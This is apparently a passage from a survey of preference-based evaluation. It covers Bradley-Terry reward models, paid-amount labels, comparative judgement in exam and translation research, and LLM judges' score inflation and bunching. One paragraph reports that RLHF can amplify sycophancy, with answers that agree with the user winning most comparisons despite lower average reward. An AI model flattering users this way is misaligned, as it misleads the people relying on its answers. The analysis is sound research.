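The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so r and r′ predict the same chance of every verdict. Within-prompt comparisons therefore fit both equally well, however many a developer collects. Each prompt's scores have their own zero point, which stays undetermined because no comparison links one prompt to another.

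Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt at 3 and 2, and two answers to another prompt at 1 and -1. Subtracting 4 from both scores for the first prompt changes them to -1 and -2. The better answer still wins about 73% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. But the highest-scoring answer overall is now one for the second prompt, and if zero is the cutoff for acceptable answers, both answers to the first prompt now fall below it.

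The constant is harmless for many purposes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on pairs without a separate reward model, proves that r and r′ also lead to the same best model in reinforcement learning. Every candidate model answers the same prompts, so c(x) adds the same amount to each model's average reward. The constant matters when a developer wants to know whether an answer is good enough to show a user, or to pick the best answers from a pool that covers many prompts.

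To find out which answers are good enough, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) lets labelers reject all the answers they are shown. Rejection has a reward of zero, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of its odds of being chosen over rejection. If labelers choose an answer three times as often as they reject all the answers, its reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive reward means that the answer is acceptable for its prompt, and the standard can be stricter for a factual question than for a creative one.

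Rho and Lee tested this with simulated labelers and a small model that wrote film reviews. A known zero point wasn't enough to keep bad answers out. Over 1,000 prompts, the reward model passed 104 unacceptable answers when given one candidate per prompt and 210 when it picked the best of 32, although average quality rose. With more candidates, the reward model is more likely to overrate a bad one. Generating the candidates in two batches and raising the passing score as their number grew cut the 210 to 63.

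*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used each of six reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of a pool of answers to 378 prompts. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt and repeated the selection. The subtraction left the ranking of answers within every prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

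Three of the six models were trained only on pairs, so their constants could have been arbitrary, but they carried useful information. One likely reason is that a single network scores the outputs for every prompt, so what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. The constants are still not very trustworthy. On a second dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores but almost none of the variation in people's ratings.

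Training on ratings can improve the per-prompt constants in a reward model's scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a small reward model to match each prompt's average rating, it selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by a version without that target. But it was slightly worse at ordering answers to the same prompt, getting 75.3% of pairs right compared with 76.1%.

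### The impossibility theorem

In the medical example, the comparisons don't show how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that any algorithm that sees only which answer is better on each prompt will fail to pick the developer's favorite model for some set of candidate models and some developer preferences.

The theorem concerns one developer's preferences, so disagreement between people plays no part in it. It assumes that these preferences meet four conditions, some of which involve mixtures, where one model answers with some probability and another model answers otherwise:

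- Completeness: the developer can rank any two models or call them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third model in the same proportion.

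With a finite number of prompts and answers, these conditions imply that a model's value is the average reward for its answers to each prompt, summed over all prompts.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model A is better on a medical prompt, and model B is better on a prompt about style. One developer values the medical improvement at 100 and the stylistic one at 0.2. Another, who runs a service for novelists, values them at 1 and 5. The developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they supply identical comparisons. The algorithm must then return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

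This result is about the worst case. If one model is better on every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum did see signs of tradeoffs in an ordinary training run on pairs, where the loss on 27 of 100 held-out examples ended higher than it started. But a higher loss on one example doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, and some examples would get worse by chance.

A model can also have a lower average reward than another model while winning nearly every comparison against it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this for answers that agree with the user. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers earn 4 points more reward than the alternative and the other 5% earn 100 points less. By the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers win about 93% of comparisons, but their average reward is 1.2 points lower.

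### Agreement rate and preference strength

The theorem treats each verdict as fixed. Real verdicts vary, and the Bradley-Terry model uses that variation to estimate the size of each gap.

Whitfill and Slocum object that the agreement rate doesn't measure preference strength. It depends on how easily people can tell which answer is better, rather than how much the difference matters to them. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious typo to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to advice that could kill. If 98 of 100 readers agree in both cases, the model assigns both improvements the same gap of ln(98/2), or about 3.9. Most preference datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so developers can't observe the agreement rate directly.

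The formula would recover preference strength if each point of difference in quality always had the same effect on people's choices. Standard training methods assume this, as *MixDPO* (2026) points out. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets the effect vary with how much attention a pair gets. Leaving aside any habit of favoring one position or format,

log odds of choosing the better answer = sensitivity × gap

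Comparisons reveal only the product. The following numbers are made up to show what that can hide:

| Difference between the answers | True gap | Sensitivity | Product | Readers who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious typo | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 98% |
| A lethal error that most readers notice | 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 98% |
| A lethal error that few readers notice | 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 55% |

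The last row is the most worrying for anyone overseeing capable models, because a serious but well-hidden error looks like a near tie, and collecting more verdicts would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

When readers see some differences more easily than others, the resulting order can even be wrong. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Readers choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. They choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair gets 100 comparisons, B wins 128 times and A wins 120, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

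According to *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), people choose more consistently when the difference in value is large relative to how dissimilar the options are, and most consistently when one option is at least as good in every respect. An answer and its misspelled copy are such a pair. In experiments with goods, lotteries and delayed payments, people contradicted their own earlier choices 15 percentage points more often when the tradeoffs were hardest than when they were easiest.

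Response times may add some of the missing information about how much two options differ. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. One choice conveyed 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Its response time conveyed 0.035 bits about the size. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models for the same reason. But people may spot a typo and a lethal error equally fast, so a developer can't tell from a quick answer which error matters more.

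### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labelers for the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. A reward model then learns to make the difference between the two answers' rewards match that amount, by minimizing

(reward of better answer - reward of worse answer - amount)²

Five labelers, some students and some freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such amounts for answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer, though apparently nobody timed them. Each pair in the training data had only one labeler. On a small separate set, labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

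On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on order alone. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain information. However, the test favors their method because only the first model was trained to predict amounts. A model can also reduce squared error just by guessing near the average, even if the amounts are mostly noise.

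The training experiments are more informative. In the first, labelers judged answers to three prompts and also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those prompts. Training on how much labelers preferred one answer to another put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on order alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 91.7% of the time and training on order 33.3%, with ties counted as right for both.

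The second experiment used a reward model instead of people. Training on amounts led to a 50% higher average reward than training on order, and it did better after 2,000 steps than training on order did after more than 14,000. But the amounts were exact, which no labeler could match, and the order labels lacked the random variation that Bradley-Terry needs to infer amounts.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the labelers' real judgments. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the test pairs by whether the answers differed mainly in substance or style.

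| Measure | Trained on order | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered as the labeler did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results fit the argument, since training on amounts led to lower accuracy on style and somewhat higher accuracy on substance than training on order. But the gains were small, and both models were close to guessing overall. The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. With one value, accuracy was 65% for amounts and 50% for order, and with another it was 34% for both.

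The labelers in these experiments saw both answers and stated how much better one was, so the evidence favors amounts over order when people compare. It does not support judging outputs alone. The amounts also leave the constant for each prompt undetermined. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this is true even with perfect data, because a payment measures only the difference between two answers. A labeler might pay the same $5 to replace a terrible answer with a bad one as to replace a good answer with an excellent one.

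### Money as a common unit

Money is more familiar than a rating scale, and five dollars is five times one dollar, whereas nobody knows whether a rating of 5 means five times the quality of a 1. But Whitfill and Slocum have to assume that a labeler values each dollar equally, however many the labeler spends. Rich and poor labelers may also name different amounts for the same improvement, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This puts labelers on a similar scale, but it would also erase a real difference if one labeler got more serious errors.

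The labelers never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum rely on evidence that stated and actual payments usually don't differ much, but that evidence comes mostly from goods people might buy for themselves. It is less clear what a labeler should offer to correct medical advice given to a stranger. The theorem is also about what the developer values, which may not be what five labelers would pay for. Some of the labels were multiples of a reference improvement worth 1 rather than amounts of money, which is close to magnitude estimation and its distorted ratios.

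Shubatt and Yang also report that when people value something by choosing from a list of prices, their valuations drift toward the middle of the list if the thing is hard to compare with those prices. People may then choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In the experiments, these reversals disappeared overall when people valued lotteries in probabilities and delayed payments in time, instead of valuing them in money. If valuations of answers drift in the same way, labelers would undervalue the correction of a lethal error, which is hard to price, and overvalue trivial improvements. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers typed in their own numbers, so the effect might be weaker for them.

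### What a defender of comparisons can answer

A developer needs only order to choose the best answer to one prompt. Even for choosing between models, order was right in 83% of cases in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment. The experiments with lines and tones suggest that amounts may also be harder to judge than order. A developer who knows that medical prompts matter most can give them more weight in training without asking labelers for amounts, but this wouldn't distinguish a lethal error from a clumsy sentence in the same medical answer.

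Labelers can also compare answers to different prompts. The two prompts' constants then no longer cancel, so the judgments give information about the gap between them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) found that such comparisons produced better reward models than within-prompt ones, especially when answers to the same prompt were too similar to tell apart. However, it used other reward models in place of human labelers, and a person may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an answer about tax. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that these comparisons make sense if one reward function underlies all judgments, but warns that the function may change too abruptly between prompts for one prompt to reveal much about another.

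Labelers can also compare whole sets of improvements. Suppose a labeler would rather correct the medical error than improve the style of 400 answers, but would choose the style improvements if there were 600. If the improvements add up, as the theorem's assumptions imply, the correction is worth between 400 and 600 style improvements. Each choice gives only an order, but together they show roughly how much the correction is worth. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only comparisons within a single prompt. Whitfill and Slocum used a comparison of this kind when they asked labelers which of two whole models they preferred, and treated the answer as the truth that both training methods had to match.

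## Does seeing two items together improve human judgment?

In 16 exercises in exam research between 1998 and 2015, the reported reliability of comparative judgement ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually achieve when they mark essays. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, find the usual explanation, that people compare better than they score, poorly supported. Advocates rarely cite anyone for it except Thurstone and Laming. Laming wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal", which advocates seldom quote. A simpler explanation for the high reliability is that the method pools many judgments of each essay.

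### Real and artificial comparisons of the same essays

Benton and Gallacher tested this explanation with their artificial comparisons, which keep the pooling but remove the side-by-side reading. They used 150 essays of about 500 words from a 2014 GCSE English exam, which students in England usually take at 16. Sixteen examiners had compared random pairs, and each essay appeared in 13.4 comparisons on average. Seventeen other examiners had each marked all 150 essays out of 40. Benton and Gallacher used these marks to make an artificial version of each real comparison, then checked how well each set of scores predicted the students' results in English coursework and English literature.

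| How the essays got their scores | Judgments per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Artificial comparisons from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
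| Average of two adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

The real comparisons predicted the students' other results better than a single mark did, but the artificial comparisons did about as well. The real ones predicted coursework slightly better, and the artificial ones predicted literature better. Neither gap is good evidence of a difference, because a correlation of 0.57 among 128 students has a margin of error of about 0.12. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from reading essays side by side. But the conditions should have favored the real comparisons, since the examiners who made them had marked that exam before and the 17 markers hadn't.

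Part of the advantage of comparisons over a single mark came from differences in how harshly examiners marked. When Benton and Gallacher adjusted the marks so that every examiner had the same average and spread, the gap shrank by between a third and a half. Two adjusted marks predicted slightly better than 13.4 comparisons.

Order alone also leaves out much of the information in the marks. The artificial comparisons used about 13 marks per essay but predicted about as well as the average of two marks.

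Comparing and marking seemed to reward the same qualities. Scores from real comparisons correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks, close to the maximum of about 0.85 that could be expected given the comparisons' reliability of 0.72. Examiners who compared essays were also no more inclined to favor long ones than examiners who marked them.

In *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Tim Gill tested individual comparisons without pooling verdicts. For each pair of exam scripts, Gill took one examiner's verdict and the order of the two original marks, which usually came from different examiners, and checked which better predicted the difference between the two students' results on their other papers in the subject. Marks did better in 16 of 20 data sets, though some of the sets overlap and so aren't independent. In one set of English scripts,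 the correlation was 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for comparisons.

Gill's result is striking because differences in severity could still distort the marks. But most of these marks were totals for a whole exam paper, which pooled an examiner's decisions on many questions, while each comparison was one quick overall decision. The marks may therefore have done better because they, too, benefited from pooling. Another possible reason is that examiners had marked the other papers with similar mark schemes, which reward similar things.

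### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

Another 18 examiners compared the same 150 essays from Benton and Gallacher's study using adaptive pairing, in which software uses earlier verdicts to choose pairs that seem close in quality. The reported reliability was 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs. If that improvement were real, the scores should also have predicted other results better. Random error weakens a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so the correlation with coursework should have risen by a factor of

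√(0.97 / 0.72) = 1.16

from 0.572 to about 0.66. It was actually 0.512, the same as for one adjusted mark. The correlation with literature was also lower than with random pairs, at 0.578.

Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability. Suppose the judges choose by flipping a coin. After one round, half the essays have a win and half have a loss, and the software starts pairing winners with winners and losers with losers. The only comparisons between the two groups are from the first round, and the winners won all of them. The Bradley-Terry model then places the groups far apart, although the results were due to luck. Random pairing would keep matching early winners with early losers, and the luck would even out.

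*Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report by Holmes, Black and Morin for the English exam regulator Ofqual, contains a similar warning about Whitehouse and Pollitt's study of geography essays. That study used adaptive pairing and reported very high reliability, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with ordinary marks.

### What examiners can achieve in the same time

In Benton and Gallacher's study, comparing essays took more time than marking them to predict other results about equally well. Examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays, or 1.75 minutes per essay, whereas markers estimated that marking one took about 7 minutes. But each essay needed many comparisons, so comparing took as long in total as marking every essay three times. It predicted other results about as well as marking every essay twice.

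In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) recorded the times with software. They divided 450 GCSE English essays into three sets of 150 with the same spread of original marks. Fifteen examiners compared pairs from one set and ranked packs of ten from another. Ten of them also gave simplified marks to the remaining set. A simplified mark was a level from 0 to 6 for content and organization and a level from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. In ordinary marking, examiners also choose an exact mark within each level. The researchers tested each method by how well it predicted the same student's mark on an essay from another English exam.

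| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mark | 1 | 149 | Not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Simplified marks | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Simplified marks | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Simplified marks | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Simplified marks | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
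| Comparisons | 8 | 243 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Rankings | 2 packs | 102 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Rankings | 4 packs | 204 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Rankings | 7.5 packs | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

A simplified mark took 3.1 minutes, about a third of the time for an ordinary one, and predicted almost as well. Three simplified marks took about as long as one ordinary mark and predicted better. Comparisons took nearly twice as long to reach the same correlation of 0.71.

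The differences in prediction between simplified marks, comparisons and rankings weren't statistically significant, partly because the examiners judged different essays with each method. The methods' reliability figures also aren't strictly comparable. Rankings had the highest reliability in the table but predicted the other essay worst, although ordinary marks also predicted somewhat less well for that set of essays.

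Walland and Benton report a follow-up in which examiners used comparisons instead of marks to score the essay being predicted. The original comparisons still predicted it no better, which suggests that marks had not done well simply because that essay was also marked.

Holmes and colleagues found comparing answers more efficient than marking them. They had 12 to 15 examiners judge 60 answers to each of three history questions, and took marks for the same answers from a parallel study. With all the judgments pooled, marks, rankings and comparisons predicted students' results on a second history paper about equally well, with average correlations between 0.56 and 0.58. For one question, the researchers then removed comparisons at random to see how few they needed. Five comparisons per answer predicted results as well as two marks did, and took 12.5 minutes instead of an estimated 30.

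However, Holmes and colleagues didn't time the marking. They assumed it took about as long as ranking, which the examiners said took 15 minutes per answer. Walland and Benton's figure for English essays was 9 minutes per mark, so two marks would take only 18 minutes, although history answers may take longer. Five comparisons per answer was also close to the point where the statistical model stopped working, so an exam board would need more than five to be safe.

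The ranking task tests the effect of seeing answers together more directly. Each examiner put all 60 answers in order, using six or seven anchors a principal examiner chose as clear examples of different levels. On average, one examiner's order correlated 0.59 with the principal examiner's order, compared with 0.57 for one examiner's marks. Examiners also agreed with each other about equally under both methods, with average correlations of 0.52 for rankings and 0.53 for marks. Pooling and severity can't affect these figures, because each order came from one person. If seeing answers together helped much, rankings should have done better. But most of the examiners who ranked the answers had less experience with that exam than those who marked them, which could have hidden a benefit.

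### Paintings and translations

Experts agreed with each other more when they compared Chinese paintings than when they rated them individually in a study by Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts judged 50 landscapes, 50 figure paintings and 50 paintings of flowers and birds, with five experts for each type. They judged five qualities, including composition, brush technique and coloration. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5, then took a two-day break and compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

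Those two figures reflect very different amounts of work. For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others. The comparisons took 108 hours in total and the ratings took 7, so the experts could have rated every painting about 15 times in the time they spent comparing them. Pooling 24 comparisons would make an expert's ranking more stable even if seeing two paintings together didn't help.

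Zhao and colleagues say that further tests equalized the number of experts and the number of judgments. In the first test, a ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five, compared with 0.791 for one expert's ratings. But each expert still made about 24 comparisons per painting, so this test equalized only the number of experts.

The other, much more useful test compared experts' direct verdicts on each of the 612 pairs with the order implied by their two ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but their ratings agreed on only 28.7%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Comparisons did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

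Pooling and severity can't explain this advantage, because the test compares one verdict with two ratings by the same person, but the coarse rating scale might. If one expert gives two paintings a 4 and another gives them a 4 and a 3, the test counts a disagreement, even if both experts slightly prefer the first painting. Some experts also rarely used the middle of the scale, which makes ties more likely. One gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of ratings. The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity may have helped the comparisons too. But they could consult reference paintings for each score while rating, which should have helped the ratings.

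In Song and colleagues' translation study, scores rarely tied because they came from detailed error marks. The same three professional translators judged each translation by all three methods. The table gives the translators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Languages | Marking errors in one translation | Marking errors side by side | Choosing the better translation side by side |
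|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Agreement rose most when the translators saw both translations and also marked the errors in each. Choosing the better one without marking errors produced a small gain for Chinese and almost none for German. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors made the decision clearer, whereas translators who only chose had to weigh accuracy and style in their heads. The gains in agreement weren't statistically significant.

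Seeing translations together had a larger effect on how consistently people marked errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both translations 27% of the time if they saw them one at a time, and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

However, consistency also improved between translations that the translators never saw together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Perhaps working with pairs taught the translators to notice more errors. They also did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and the side-by-side marking in 2024, so experience gained in between may explain some of the improvement. Subtracting this gain from the gain for translations they did see together leaves about 21 percentage points for Chinese and 16 for German, which is a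 rough estimate of the benefit of seeing both translations at once.

The side-by-side method also helped translators find real errors. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one Chinese-to-English system and found many accuracy errors that the translators had missed when they saw only one translation.

Translation researchers have switched from scoring to comparing and back. In 2007, WMT, a leading series of machine-translation conferences, replaced five-point scores with rankings of five translations to improve agreement between judges. In 2016 it returned to absolute scores, now from 0 to 100, which are reliable when at least 15 judgments are pooled for each item. As machine translation improved, excellent human translations sometimes scored below machine ones, so in 2021 WMT introduced error marking by experts.

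### When scores and preferences conflict

Bansal and colleagues found that people's scores and stated preferences differed for nearly six in ten of 500 pairs of model answers, but most of these conflicts involved ties. In 27.5% of pairs, the scores were tied but people preferred one answer. In another 17.5%, one answer had a higher score but people called the pair a tie. Scores and preferences favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs, so the overall figure may overstate how often seeing answers together changes people's minds.

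The scores and the comparisons also came from different people, 13 in each group. Even on the same task, one person's preference matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore account for some of the reversals.

Bansal and colleagues also had people score answers shown in pairs, so they saw both answers together but still scored each one rather than choosing between them. For 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different preference from the scores given separately. The researchers think people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. That may be true, but they don't report how often two rounds of separate scores would conflict with each other, so we can't tell how much of the 58% comes from seeing the answers together and how much is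 random error.

### Why the findings might differ

Exam studies mostly measured how well judgments predict other results, while the studies of paintings and translations mostly measured how well judges agree. Judges can agree more without being more accurate. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which students and teachers separately compared reports on a chemistry experiment. Both groups produced reliable scales, with reliabilities of 0.893 and 0.874, but the students valued factual recall and the teachers valued scientific explanation. If seeing two paintings together draws every expert's attention to the same striking feature, agreement will rise whether or not that feature matters to the quality of the painting.

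Mark schemes may also reduce the advantage of comparison. Gill notes that in an earlier study with Tom Bramley, examiners judged scripts without a mark scheme and were better at relative judgments than absolute ones. A mark scheme already gives examiners a written standard, so a second script may add little. The painting experts had written criteria too, but some of the qualities they judged are hard to define. Comparison improved agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for coloration. That fits Hsee's finding that a second item helps most when people lack a clear standard.

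The length of the items could also matter. A person can look back and forth between two paintings, but an examiner has to remember the first essay while reading the second. Bramley suggested that examiners might then rely on an internal standard, which comparison is supposed to avoid. With Song and colleagues' side-by-side methods, agreement was highest for the shortest passages.

Benton and Gallacher's examiners spent only a quarter as long on each essay when comparing as when marking, yet their verdicts were about as useful as the artificial ones. Seeing two essays together may have made up for the shorter time. Walland and Benton's results make this less likely, because examiners who gave quick, simplified marks did almost as well as those who marked slowly. The extra minutes in ordinary marking may add little.

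### An experiment that could decide

No study here both isolates the effect of seeing two items together and checks people's judgments against an independent standard. A better experiment would have judges score items one at a time, score two items side by side, or choose the better of two without scoring. Every judge would do all three tasks without judging any item twice, and every pair would go through all three tasks with different judges. The same judge would score both items of a pair in the one-at-a-time task, to cancel differences in how harshly judges score. The scale would need enough levels to make ties rare.

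The researchers would convert all the scores into verdicts and check them against a standard that doesn't depend on either method, such as serious errors they had added to one item in each pair. Each possible result would point to a different explanation:

- If people do better when they score items side by side than one at a time, seeing the items together helps.
- If they do better still when they only choose, giving an order is easier than giving an amount.
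- If all three tasks are equally accurate, the advantage of comparison in other studies probably comes from pooling and from removing differences in severity.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% correct requires about 1,250 independent judgments per task. Benton and Gallacher's study had about 1,000 real comparisons. Researchers could run the experiment with and without a mark scheme, and with short and long items, to find out when comparison helps. They should also record how long each judgment takes, because a small gain in accuracy may not be worthwhile if judges could use the same time to score each item again.

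## What language-model judges lose when they give scores

If a language-model judge scores each output in a fresh prompt, neither severity nor drift toward the previous item can explain why its scores would be worse than its comparisons, so there must be another reason. The judge might get the ordering wrong, by giving the worse answer a higher score. It might lose resolution, by giving different answers the same score. Or it might get only the placement wrong, keeping the answers in the right order but giving scores that are too high or too low.

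Resolution and placement can both fail even if the judge measures quality perfectly. Suppose a judge correctly measures each paper's quality on a scale from 1 to 10, but reports 6 plus a fifth of that quality, rounded to a whole number.

| True quality | Before rounding | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 7 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 8 |

An editor who accepts every paper with a 6 or more would accept all four. The editor could correct for the high scores by raising the bar to 7, which would exclude the worst paper. But no bar would accept the paper of quality 6 and reject the one of quality 4, because both have the same score. If the judge had to find the best of four papers with qualities of 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.6, it would give each a 7 and have to guess.

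### Few scores and high scores

Scores bunch together partly because language models are biased toward certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) prompted five open models for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama and Prometheus tended toward the highest numbers, Gemma tended toward both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral often gave a 1. These biases changed when the prompt also described the scoring task. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise found built-in biases among judges, including one toward a score of 4.

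The range of the scale also affects the scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compared a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 with an ordinary five-point scale and found that 24% of scores differed by more than 10 points after conversion to a common range. Such scores reflect the judge's habits in using numbers as well as the quality of the output, much as people's magnitude estimates do.

Some judges mostly use the top of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, from August 2025, used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models, also from 2025, mostly gave scores near 10. Rewording the prompt changed the level of the GPT-OSS scores but had little effect on the order of the solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9 between prompts. However, each of those rankings averaged 64 scores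 per solution, more than most developers would pay for.

*Before the Action* (2026) found a similar ceiling when judges scored hypotheses that language models had proposed. In scientific fields, 95% to 98% of scores were 4 or higher out of 5. Comparisons of the same models produced Elo ratings 345 to 490 points apart in each field, a large gap in expected win rates. The rankings from scores and comparisons agreed only partly, with rank correlations from 0.52 to 0.82, but this disagreement doesn't show which ranking was better.

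Judges also tend to be generous to bad outputs. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models rate how relevant passages were to search queries on a scale of 0 to 3. The models were versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen3, the newest from 2025. The models rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than people had and only 5% to 12% lower. Most of the errors were small, such as calling an irrelevant passage marginally relevant.

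Comparison helped these models only when their verdicts were consistent. Yu, Li and colleagues had them choose the more relevant of two passages, showing each pair in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 24% to 45% of pairs. When the verdicts agreed, they were correct 85% to 93% of the time. With a weak judge, switching from scoring to comparison may therefore replace tied scores with contradictory verdicts.

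A judge that ranks answers better than another can still score them less accurately. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports this for three judges that evaluate answers about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, had the highest correlation with people's ratings (0.46) but the largest average error, 1.12 points on a five-point scale. A Phi-4 model from Microsoft had the lowest correlation (0.30) and the smallest error, 1.01 points. All three judges gave scores near 3 to many answers that a person had rated 1, and underrated the best answers. Even a perfect judge would show some of this pattern, because only one person rated each answer, and an answer that one person rates 1 is often a little better than that.

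### Scores that mostly reflect the prompt

A judge can also look accurate if its scores reflect which prompts get good answers but not which answer to a prompt is best. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 90 and 86, and two answers to a hard question deserve 50 and 46. A judge gives the first pair 86 and 90 and the second pair 46 and 50. It scores the worse answer higher both times, yet its scores correlate at 0.98 with the true ones.

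Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Meta's Llama models. An August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the dataset, which are only a proxy for true quality.

The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers. It fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which left only differences between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had higher-scoring answers. That agreement doesn't help a developer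 choose the best answer to a particular prompt.

Easy pairs can make a judge look even better. The dataset also included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Adding those answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

GPT-5 could have given 101 different scores but used only about 20. It gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 66.5% of the time, but their reference scores were equal only 16.1% of the time.

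### Choosing the best answer to one prompt

The practical question is how much a developer gains by letting the judge choose. Landesberg measures this with recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices - quality of random choices) / (quality of the best answers - quality of random choices)

All three terms are averages over prompts. A recovery of 0% means doing no better than choosing at random, and 100% means always choosing the best answer.

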